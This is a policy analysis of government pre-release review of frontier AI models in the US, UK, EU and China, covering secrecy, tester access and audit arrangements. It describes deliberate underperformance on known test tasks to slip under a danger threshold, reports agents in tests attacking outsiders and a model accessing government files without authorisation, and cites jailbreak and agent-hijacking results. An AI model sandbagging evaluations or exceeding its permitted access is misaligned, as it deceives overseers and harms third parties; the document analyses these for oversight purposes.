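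The practice has continued under the finished framework. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". CBS News notes that neither side has to publish a review's result or even say that one took place. A company could therefore advertise that its model had completed the government's 30-day review, and customers would not know whether the model had done well or the 30 days had just run out. By December Congress had several bills before it on blocking dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that one of them, the MONITOR Act, would in effect formalise the current approach.

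### CAISI loses its voice

CAISI was the obvious body to run these reviews because it had spent years testing models before release, had working relationships with the main developers, and could share its findings as a civilian agency. The June order does not mention CAISI and only requires consultation with the Commerce Department, to which it belongs.

The centre was already struggling to keep a director. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns four days into the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted when they realised he had worked for Anthropic. Conflict-of-interest rules like those Khan proposes could have addressed that concern. But the administration was feuding with Anthropic at the time, and some officials thought the feud was the real reason for his removal. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in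 July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute became acting director.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter. The White House also had CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Some in the administration resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order created a new group to do CAISI's job. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's power.

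Hyperdimensional goes further and describes a reported stop-work order that barred CAISI's staff even from talking to other agencies. The news report does not support this. It says CAISI was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with the rest of government. An earlier, broader order may have existed, but the evidence for the halt to publication is much stronger.

That halt alone did harm, because outsiders lost the only regular account of what the American government's testers had found, just as those tests began to affect which models people could use. CAISI could still find problems and tell developers about them. According to AP, members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In November the centre still had no permanent head and was not publishing.

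### The accord of 29 September

The administration also had the companies agree to check themselves. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The companies promised four layers of control. Each would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, set up an internal team to make sure the monitoring worked, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system.

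The accord is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. In November the administration still had not said how it would monitor them. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, says the deal has a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). Her question is fair, even though her firm sells this kind of audit and would gain from stricter rules about who may carry one out.

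CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates officials set when they met the signatories on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will apply. The auditors could use that month to prepare, but a company that has already picked its auditor and then helps write the standard has considerable control over whether it passes.

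The dates still improve on the original promise, because outsiders can see whether a company has met them. It is less clear what outsiders will learn from the audits, since the auditors report to a committee of the company's board and none of the published commitments includes releasing their findings.

The officials who follow up on the accord belong to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump formed on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports directly to the president and his chief of staff. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, its task is to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It therefore has little reason to publicise an audit that embarrasses a leading American company.

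### Thirty records, sixty pages

The White House said it had finished the review framework by the 1 August deadline, but it would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the large companies had read the rules, while officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

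Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. It later narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse for software flaws, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for these arrangements. The narrowed request does not include test questions or attack techniques.

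On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted. The government claimed that it could not reasonably separate out any part of the records for release. One record is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under three exemptions, for classified information, information that another law makes secret, and privileged discussions inside the government.

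Some of those seven pages may well be properly classified, but it is harder to believe that all of them are, including the definition of a covered model. The White House had already hinted that secrecy was partly a preference. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a spokesperson said that the White House would not share material with everyone merely because it was unclassified, which is not a national security argument.

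### The argument that publication would help attackers

Critics of the framework accept part of the security argument for secrecy. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Publishing tests that draw on intelligence about real hacking groups could also reveal how the NSA obtained that intelligence. Even a score alone may help an attacker decide which model to steal.

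Secrecy protects the test from the developer as well. Companies usually want high scores, but a high score here brings government attention, so the temptation is to do badly. Take an invented benchmark of 200 tasks on which any model that solves at least half counts as covered. A model that can solve 60% of them scores 120 and is covered. If the developer knows 100 of the tasks, it can train the model to fail half of those it would otherwise have solved. The model then solves 30 of the known tasks and 60 of the unknown ones:

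(30 + 60) / 200 = 45%

A developer that knows the test tasks can make its model do badly on them, so that the model scores below the threshold but is as dangerous as before. The developer cannot do this if all the tasks are secret. If only half are secret, a tester who compares the two halves will notice that the model does suspiciously badly on the known ones.

These are strong reasons to hide the tasks, the exploits and some of the intelligence, but weak reasons to hide which kinds of skill the tests cover, how long a review can last or what a company can do if it disagrees. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that the NSA has 30 days for a review. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* similarly argues that targeted restrictions would be enough and that the government could safely publish its definitions and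 criteria.

### The argument that nobody can contest, repeat or improve a secret standard

De Mooy writes that a developer cannot meaningfully challenge a decision it does not understand. She proposes giving developers a written explanation and an appeal to a different government authority. The June order provides neither, and it states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

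Large companies can manage without formal rights to some extent. Anthropic got its models back in under three weeks, and OpenAI seems content with how officials handled Astra. A small open-source developer without contacts in Washington has no such route. Neither case helps members of the public, who might want to contest an approval rather than a refusal. Homeland Security News Wire raises concerns about both kinds of decision, because people can suspect favouritism when the government clears a model and a grudge when it blocks one, and the government cannot dispel either suspicion if it keeps the process secret.

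Testers find mistakes by repeating tests. UK AISI disclosed that a faulty prompt had misled some of its agents in July, and that a configuration error had given models an unfair advantage in a later test. The NSA's testers presumably make similar errors, but the only people who might notice are colleagues who have the same clearances and often share the same assumptions.

The history of compute thresholds shows how public criticism can improve a standard. American proposals have used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training as the point at which a model needs extra scrutiny, and the EU uses 10<sup>25</sup>. Because these numbers are public, critics could explain what is wrong with them. De Mooy points out that a developer can arrange its training to stay just under the limit, that better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute, and that a little additional training can change what a model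 does without exceeding the limit. She concludes that compute is a useful first screen but a bad definition of danger. The NSA's threshold measures ability directly and may be much better, but it may also have an obvious flaw that outside researchers can't point out because the threshold is secret.

De Mooy's main precedent is export control. For decades, encryption rules specified the key length, in bits, at which a product needed a licence, so companies knew whether they needed one even though the government's methods of assessing products stayed classified.

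The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a company can count the bits in its own key but cannot score its own model on a test it has never seen. It would therefore learn very little from a published pass mark for a secret benchmark. The government would also need to publish practice tasks of about the same difficulty, or describe the abilities it worries about precisely enough for a company to build its own test. This takes work, and the practice tasks could help a developer train a model to fail. But a developer that can estimate where its model stands before training ends can plan for a review, which also benefits the government.

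### What a review could publish

Most of the disagreement is about the review as a whole, and much of it disappears when one considers each part separately. The division below draws on De Mooy's proposals and what UK AISI already publishes.

| Part of the review | Officials could publish | Officials could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The kinds of ability that make a model covered, and the strength of evidence needed | Intelligence about particular attackers |
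| The tasks | How many there are, the skills they cover, retired examples | Tasks still in use, and working exploits |
| The method | The number of runs, the time and tools allowed, whether safeguards were on | Ways around the safeguards |
| The result | A score or range, how uncertain it is, and what the testers could not check | Details of a flaw until the developer has fixed it |
| The decision | The outcome, its date, the reasons and the legal basis | Specific technical findings behind the reasons |
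| Access | Which organisations get a model early, and how officials chose them | The security arrangements for that access |

UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 shows that a government tester can give readers enough information to judge a model's safeguards without revealing how to defeat them. The institute disclosed that it had found a universal jailbreak, that this had taken six hours of expert effort, and that it had not verified the repair. The disclosure may have encouraged a few attackers, but customers also learned that the safeguards were weaker than they might have assumed, and OpenAI had a public reason to fix them.

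Test results are the hardest part to publish safely. If a tester finds that a model already on the market can do something very dangerous and the developer has no fix, publishing immediately could be reckless, so a delay is reasonable as long as it has an end. De Mooy wants the government to promptly announce any restriction that results from a review, state the basis for it, and publish yearly figures on how many models it has reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. She would also let a model be released by default when the time limit expires, unless the government invokes a legal power to stop it. That protects developers from indefinite delay, but like OpenAI's blueprint, it would let a dangerous model through if the testers had too few staff to finish in time.

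Someone outside the reviewing agencies still has to check whatever stays secret. This can be done without publishing the tests. A second team with security clearances could rerun a sample of the classified tasks and report to Congress on whether it got the same answers. GAO would be a natural choice, since it tested chatbots in the spring and published a result while keeping its methods secret. But Hickok notes that the order gives GAO no role and does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress.

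## Can verifiers in other countries still test the models?

Foreign governments could do some of the checking that the June order leaves out. Officials in Washington cannot tell a foreign tester to stop publishing, although they can influence whether that tester gets a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. It withdrew the request in October, but the British minister who had lobbied for the change would not promise that it would last.

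### What a second country's test adds

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI had roughly 100 employees in May, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. CAISI has far less money and has stopped publishing. Without the British institute, the public would have had almost no government findings about new American models in the second half of 2026.

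A second team is useful even when the first is competent, because nobody has settled how to test AI agents. In La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an AP report, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the booking is correct, so they can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Two teams that design their own tests are less likely to miss the same mistake.

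The two governments also want different things. Washington wants American companies to lead, so a bad test result for one of them is awkward. Britain has less at stake in any single American company, although it isn't neutral, since it hopes to keep a place in the industry. It also has its own safety to protect, because a country can be harmed by a model it neither built nor approved. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that in September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

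The earlier invented numbers also show how much a second test can add. If the American tester is the one under pressure, its pass alone leaves an outsider only about 73% confident that a model is safe. Now add an honest British tester whose mistakes are unrelated to the American ones. Out of 1,000 models, both testers pass about 632 of the 700 safe ones and 48 of the 300 unsafe ones:

P(safe | both pass) = 632 / (632 + 48) ≈ 0.93

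If both testers are honest, the figure is about 98%. But the gain depends on their mistakes being unrelated. If both testers rely on the same tools from the developer and therefore miss the same dangers, the second test adds little.

### How Britain lost access to a model

Britain tested American models before the US government had its own testing agreements with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed non-binding agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saying that the UK institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that year.

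Such tests became routine, but the British government was selective about disclosing them. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If a government mentions access only when it has good news, it is hard for outsiders to tell when access has been lost.

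Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI, though similar American organisations did get the model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

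By contrast, OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, at about the same time. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, mentioned both cases in a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. This suggests that Anthropic had not singled Britain out.

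De Zoete also argued that UK AISI could still test a range of models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Testing those models is a reasonable way to track what AI in general can do, but a poor substitute for testing Mythos 5.1, because models of similar ability can behave differently, as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did in UK AISI's July incident.

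Parliament was having its own trouble getting access to UK AISI. On 7 September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that the committee had asked in July to meet the institute, waited almost two months for a reply, and then been offered a date when its members were unavailable. UK AISI can publish what the US government will not, but British legislators also need to be able to question the institute.

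### The American request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Sean Cairncross, whose office made the request, had helped stop CAISI from publishing in June. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the policy had applied to "every new frontier model".

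It is still unclear who decided to keep Mythos 5.1 from Britain. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit it, while Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says a White House order prompted the restriction. The second account has some support, because Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access, including foreign ones. But there is no public evidence that the request had reached Anthropic by 1 September. The company may simply have been cautious after the government cut off two of its models in June.

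UK AISI's early test of Astra is compatible with a policy that American agencies test models first. OpenAI had submitted Astra for the White House's review, so American agencies may have finished testing it before the British started. The request may also have come after the British test.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its decision. Reuters repeated the report but had no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Narayan gave stronger confirmation the next day, announcing that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Bloomberg also reported the reversal (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing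 Trump Policy*).

The terms are much less certain than the reversal. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg describes a written agreement, a guaranteed number of days or a list of models. Narayan named only Argon, so his announcement does not show that UK AISI received Mythos 5.1. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In December, UK AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it still had access to new OpenAI models.

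### Europe's long wait for Mythos

The European Union had more trouble getting access than Britain did. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April and at first offered it almost exclusively to American organisations, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*. The company wanted vetted institutions to find and repair software flaws before attackers could exploit them. UK AISI was among the first testers outside the United States, but the European Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had no access.

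In early May Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA officials to discuss the model, reportedly because the invitation had come at short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own cyber model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that European regulators depended on companies to volunteer access.

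Both companies answered to the US government, so the difference in May came from their own decisions. OpenAI also stood to gain from looking helpful while a competitor was refusing. Anthropic could reply that an unusually dangerous model called for more care about who received it.

The EU was not fully ready either. When the Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer, it could not yet say whether ENISA, the AI Office or another department would receive the model, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU then had to set up a secure way to use the model.

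Anthropic and the EU spent months negotiating the type and scope of that access. The American directive of 12 June made the talks harder. It was in force for 19 of the 104 days between the San Francisco meeting and the Commission's announcement on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, so the directive alone cannot account for most of the delay. But Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that foreign institutions' access remained uncertain even after Washington had eased the restrictions.

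Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA had by then also received GPT-6 Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, so Mythos 5, the model it had waited for, was already out of date when the Commission announced the access.

Access came less than six weeks after the Commission could start enforcing the EU's AI Act. In May, the Commission's spokesman had said that it would secure access to Mythos if necessary once its powers began, according to IAPP. That prospect may have influenced Anthropic, but the Commission attributed the result to "constructive engagement" and did not mention a legal order. Access also went to a cybersecurity agency, whose work on Mythos may help protect European computers without checking Anthropic's wider safety claims.

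Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in November that the largest companies had answered its requests for information about how they use outside experts to test their models, and that the AI Office was studying the replies. She admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg later reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks, though the decision could be delayed until January (Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information.

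The table separates the companies' decisions from the American government's.

| Episode in 2026 | What the company decided | What the US government did |
|---|---|---|
| First Mythos model, April | Anthropic limited it to selected organisations, nearly all American, but included UK AISI | No known requirement |
| Offers to the EU, May | OpenAI offered a model early in the month; Anthropic did so at the end | No known requirement |
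| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Anthropic switched both off for everyone | Ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals |
| GPT-6 Astra, by early September | OpenAI gave it to UK AISI before release, and later to ENISA | Reviewed it under the voluntary framework |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic gave it only to American organisations | Discussed wider access with Anthropic; may already have asked it to wait |
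| Gemini 4 Argon, October | Google gave it to UK AISI | Had dropped its request that Britain wait |

### Are there good reasons to test in America first?

The American official's main reason was that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. This makes sense for a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Narayan said that two British government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. An agency that could repair 50 flaws a day would need 20 days to repair 1,000, and it would want as few people as possible using the model in the meantime.

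But the argument supports only a time-limited head start, and it applies to Britain too, because British agencies use much of the same software and also need time to repair it. A test by a close ally's safety institute would not obviously endanger American systems either, particularly when Anthropic was already giving Mythos 5.1 to private organisations in the United States.

Another reason to limit the number of testers is to prevent leaks, since each one adds people and computers that a spy could target. Washington could also cite an incident in July, when agents in UK AISI's tests attacked outsiders over a live internet connection. It might fairly ask for proof of better controls before the institute received a more capable model with its safeguards off.

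The greatest theft risk probably comes from weaknesses in AI companies' own security rather than from outside testers. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, told the Guardian that the companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. Outside testers usually work over a remote connection while the model stays on the company's computers, so excluding them does nothing to protect those computers. Excluding them does reduce the chance that a working jailbreak or a sensitive test result will leak, but the two governments could also handle that risk with security rules for the testers.

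The official also said that American agencies should go first "because they're American companies". This reason is political and, unlike the need to repair software, could apply indefinitely. Going first also gives the home government some control over what the second tester can discover. If American agencies find a serious fault and the developer repairs it before UK AISI receives the model, users are safer, but UK AISI cannot tell how dangerous the original version was or whether the Americans missed anything else in it.

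### When a delay becomes a refusal

A rule about who tests first can also limit how thoroughly the second country tests. Suppose a developer finishes a model 35 days before launch. If American and British teams test at the same time, each has 35 days. If the Americans go first and take 30, the British have five, unless the developer postpones the launch. Five days can still be useful, since UK AISI needed only hours to find the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. But five days would probably not be enough to design and run a study as large as the one on Astra's supply-chain attacks.

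Narayan announced the restored access 41 days after Mythos 5.1 launched. Even if UK AISI received the model that day, American organisations had already been using it for almost six weeks, so the delay amounted to a refusal of pre-release testing.

Testing after release still has some value because a tester can warn users, and a developer that runs the model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw it. But by then customers depend on the product, and attackers may already have found the weaknesses that the test finds. Mythos 5.1 was a partial exception, since so few organisations had it that a late British test could still have come before a wider release.

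Foreign verifiers can at least test a public model as customers, with its normal safeguards on. To test a model that is available only to selected Americans, they need the developer's agreement and, in practice, the US government's tolerance.

### Could a law guarantee foreign access?

Britain has no law that would compel OpenAI or Anthropic to provide a model, and moving its testers to California would not help, because the June directive also covered foreign nationals there. Britain therefore depends on good relations with both the companies and the White House, which could make UK AISI reluctant to publish something embarrassing. The institute showed no such reluctance on 28 September, when it published unflattering results on Astra four days after the American request became public. But those results embarrassed a company, and a finding that American agencies had approved a dangerous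 model would test the institute's independence more severely.

The EU can threaten a company with fines or exclusion from its market, which gives it leverage over models sold in Europe but much less over one offered only to Americans. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to this summer's incidents, and Mint notes that the Act contains exemptions for research. A developer might argue that a model still in internal testing counts as research. If that argument succeeded, the EU would have little power to demand access to the model before release.

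American and European law could also conflict. If the Commission ordered a developer to hand over a model while an American export directive forbade it, the developer would have to break one of the laws or keep the model out of Europe. It would probably obey the American government, which controls far more of its business. Trump has already accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, so the Commission would also have to expect retaliation.

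Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers. Such teams could see a model long before release, but the American government would have to allow foreign officials into some of the country's most sensitive workplaces. Martino Lena argues that access is only a first step, because the developer still decides what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. She wants a public classification that makes those choices visible without dictating them. Foreign verifiers could then examine a developer's choices even if the American government denied them access to the model.

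## How does China's state oversight work, and can outsiders check it?

The Chinese government reviews AI services before the public can use them and can refuse to let them launch. Outsiders can check the models fairly well, but they see much less of this review. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the files of numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. Foreign testers can therefore often examine a leading Chinese model soon after its launch, even when they have to wait for an American one.

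### What a developer does before launch

The main rules, in force since August 2023, are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, enforces them for services offered to the public in mainland China. A draft would have required a security assessment of every such service. The final text requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023), roughly those that could influence or organise large numbers of people.

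In practice the process has five steps.

1. The developer works out which procedure applies. A company that has built or fine-tuned a model, or runs one itself, needs a full filing. A company whose app uses somebody else's filed model needs only a registration.
2. It files its algorithm with the CAC, under a system that began with rules for recommendation algorithms.
3. It assesses the service against a technical standard and submits a report.
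4. Provincial officials review the application, and national officials then review it again.
5. If the service passes, the CAC adds it to a list that it publishes periodically.

The developer therefore supplies the first evidence about its own product. The *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, an earlier version of the standard, calls for providers to carry out the assessment and submit the results. Officials can also demand information from providers and halt foreign services that break the rules, according to *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024). But the public list shows only which services passed, and the assessment reports go to the regulator.

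*What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) reports that the CAC had completed 988 filings and 598 registrations by 30 June 2026. That is about 29 filings a month since the rules took effect. Officials could hardly give each one the weeks of testing that UK AISI gives a frontier model, although they may examine the few that matter most much more closely.

The filing process generally doesn't cover internal research or systems used only by a company's own staff. The July attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test at OpenAI, so a similar attack originating in China could start with a model that had never gone through the process.

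### A test of content more than of danger

The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, dates from April 2025 and comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) describes its 31 categories of risk, which cover content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and the reliability of the service. The earlier version also had 31, 29 of them kinds of illegal or "unhealthy" information. Some were not political, such as the promotion of ethnic hatred and gender discrimination (*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, 2024). But a provider must also show that its model upholds "core socialist values".

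The standard has strengths as a test. It sets minimum amounts of test data and a maximum level of risk for a service. It is also public, unlike the NSA's benchmark and the White House's rules for using it.

Its weakness is what it leaves out. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and they recommend that regulators start requiring tests for catastrophic risks. A pass under the present standard says little about whether a model could help build a biological weapon or evade human control. In the earlier invented example, an outsider starts out 70% confident that a model is safe. If a test never looks for the danger in question, it will pass safe and unsafe models equally often, say 95% of the time:

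P(safe | pass) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.70

The outsider has learned nothing about that danger, however honest the tester was.

Enforcement has the same emphasis. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI regulation in 2025, reports that penalties mostly concerned content and missing filings. In June 2025, for example, Shanghai officials summoned the makers of a companion app, Zhumengdao, over vulgar conversations with its characters. However, under national guidelines from that September, providers should immediately report some serious AI incidents, such as those affecting more than 10,000 users. The guidelines' examples of serious incidents include large data leaks and grave violations of core socialist values.

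China's leaders have nevertheless addressed severe AI risks. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated that September, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it is not binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing to write new binding law. A revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a clause that mentions monitoring and assessing AI risks.

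By late 2026, China still had no binding tests for these risks. Zhang Linghan, a Beijing law professor who helped shape the 2023 measures, says frontier regulation does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) quotes an interview in which she says it relies mostly on researchers' ethics and on "timely reporting to the government". In early November, the country's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for developers.

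### Who studies the severe risks?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's closest equivalent to UK AISI in dealing with foreigners. It began in February 2025, just before the Paris AI summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents it as a way for China to get a seat among the national institutes, whose network initially left China out. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers its claim to government support credible but the exact relationship unclear.

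CnAISDA brings people together, but there is little public evidence that it tests models before release, as UK AISI does. Its July 2026 session on evaluation and standards took place behind closed doors, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). China has since increased its diplomatic support for a proposed world AI body.

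More of the technical work happens in state-backed laboratories. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published a voluntary framework for developers to manage catastrophic risks. It sets "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that a model should not cross. One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, and the framework names tests that would show whether a model is getting close to it.

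The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tests companies' models. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models that write code: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". One concern was how often a model let an amateur produce complete attack code, a kind of danger that the filing standard does not cover.

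But CAICT did not name the two high-risk models. According to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, the institute anonymises most of its results. In another test, it reported that harmful output rose 200% when testers tried to manipulate a model identified only as "a domestic reasoning large model". Without names, customers cannot tell which models to avoid, and other testers cannot try to repeat the findings. CAICT may withhold the names to keep companies cooperating, since they register for these tests voluntarily.

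Beijing has its own safety institute, Beijing-AISI. Its head, Zeng Yi, co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The study assessed 24 countries and found that most were weaker at evaluation, verification and accountability than at setting up institutions. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Chinese experts are thus willing to acknowledge these weaknesses in public, though the study's summary presents them as shared across countries and does not single out China.

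More Chinese AI developers have pledged to test their models than have published results. Seventeen companies pledged in December 2024 to assess their models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills, but it did not publish the results. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk tests. By July 2026 the figure was five of ten, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a podcast that Anthropic sponsors. The two counts cover different sets of companies, so they are weak evidence of improvement.

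Three Chinese companies also promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish frameworks for severe risks, and none had done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote. Several other signatories had broken the same promise. The podcast's host, Nathan, guesses that Chinese companies regard setting standards as the government's job and think it would be presumptuous to publish their own. If he is right, a company with nothing to hide may stay silent because it is waiting for the government to act.

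### What outsiders can learn from open weights

A tester who downloads a model's weights does not need the developer's cooperation or Beijing's permission. TechCentral points out that no authority can recall a model once its weights are public. This means a mistaken release cannot be undone, but also that testers keep their copy after an unwelcome result and other teams can test the identical files years later.

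A model's weights do not record what data the developer used, which dangerous versions it built or what went wrong in its data centres. The version customers use on the company's own website can also include filters that a tester running only the weights will not encounter.

China's rules apply to the service, not the model underneath. The CAC might therefore approve a chatbot whose filters work well while a foreign laboratory finds the downloaded model easy to misuse, and both could be correct. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Chinese officials seem relaxed about open weights partly because they believe they could suppress a dangerous model at home by pressuring cloud companies. Other governments mostly lack that option.

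### The American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has made the most use of published Chinese weights. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. Its first report, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

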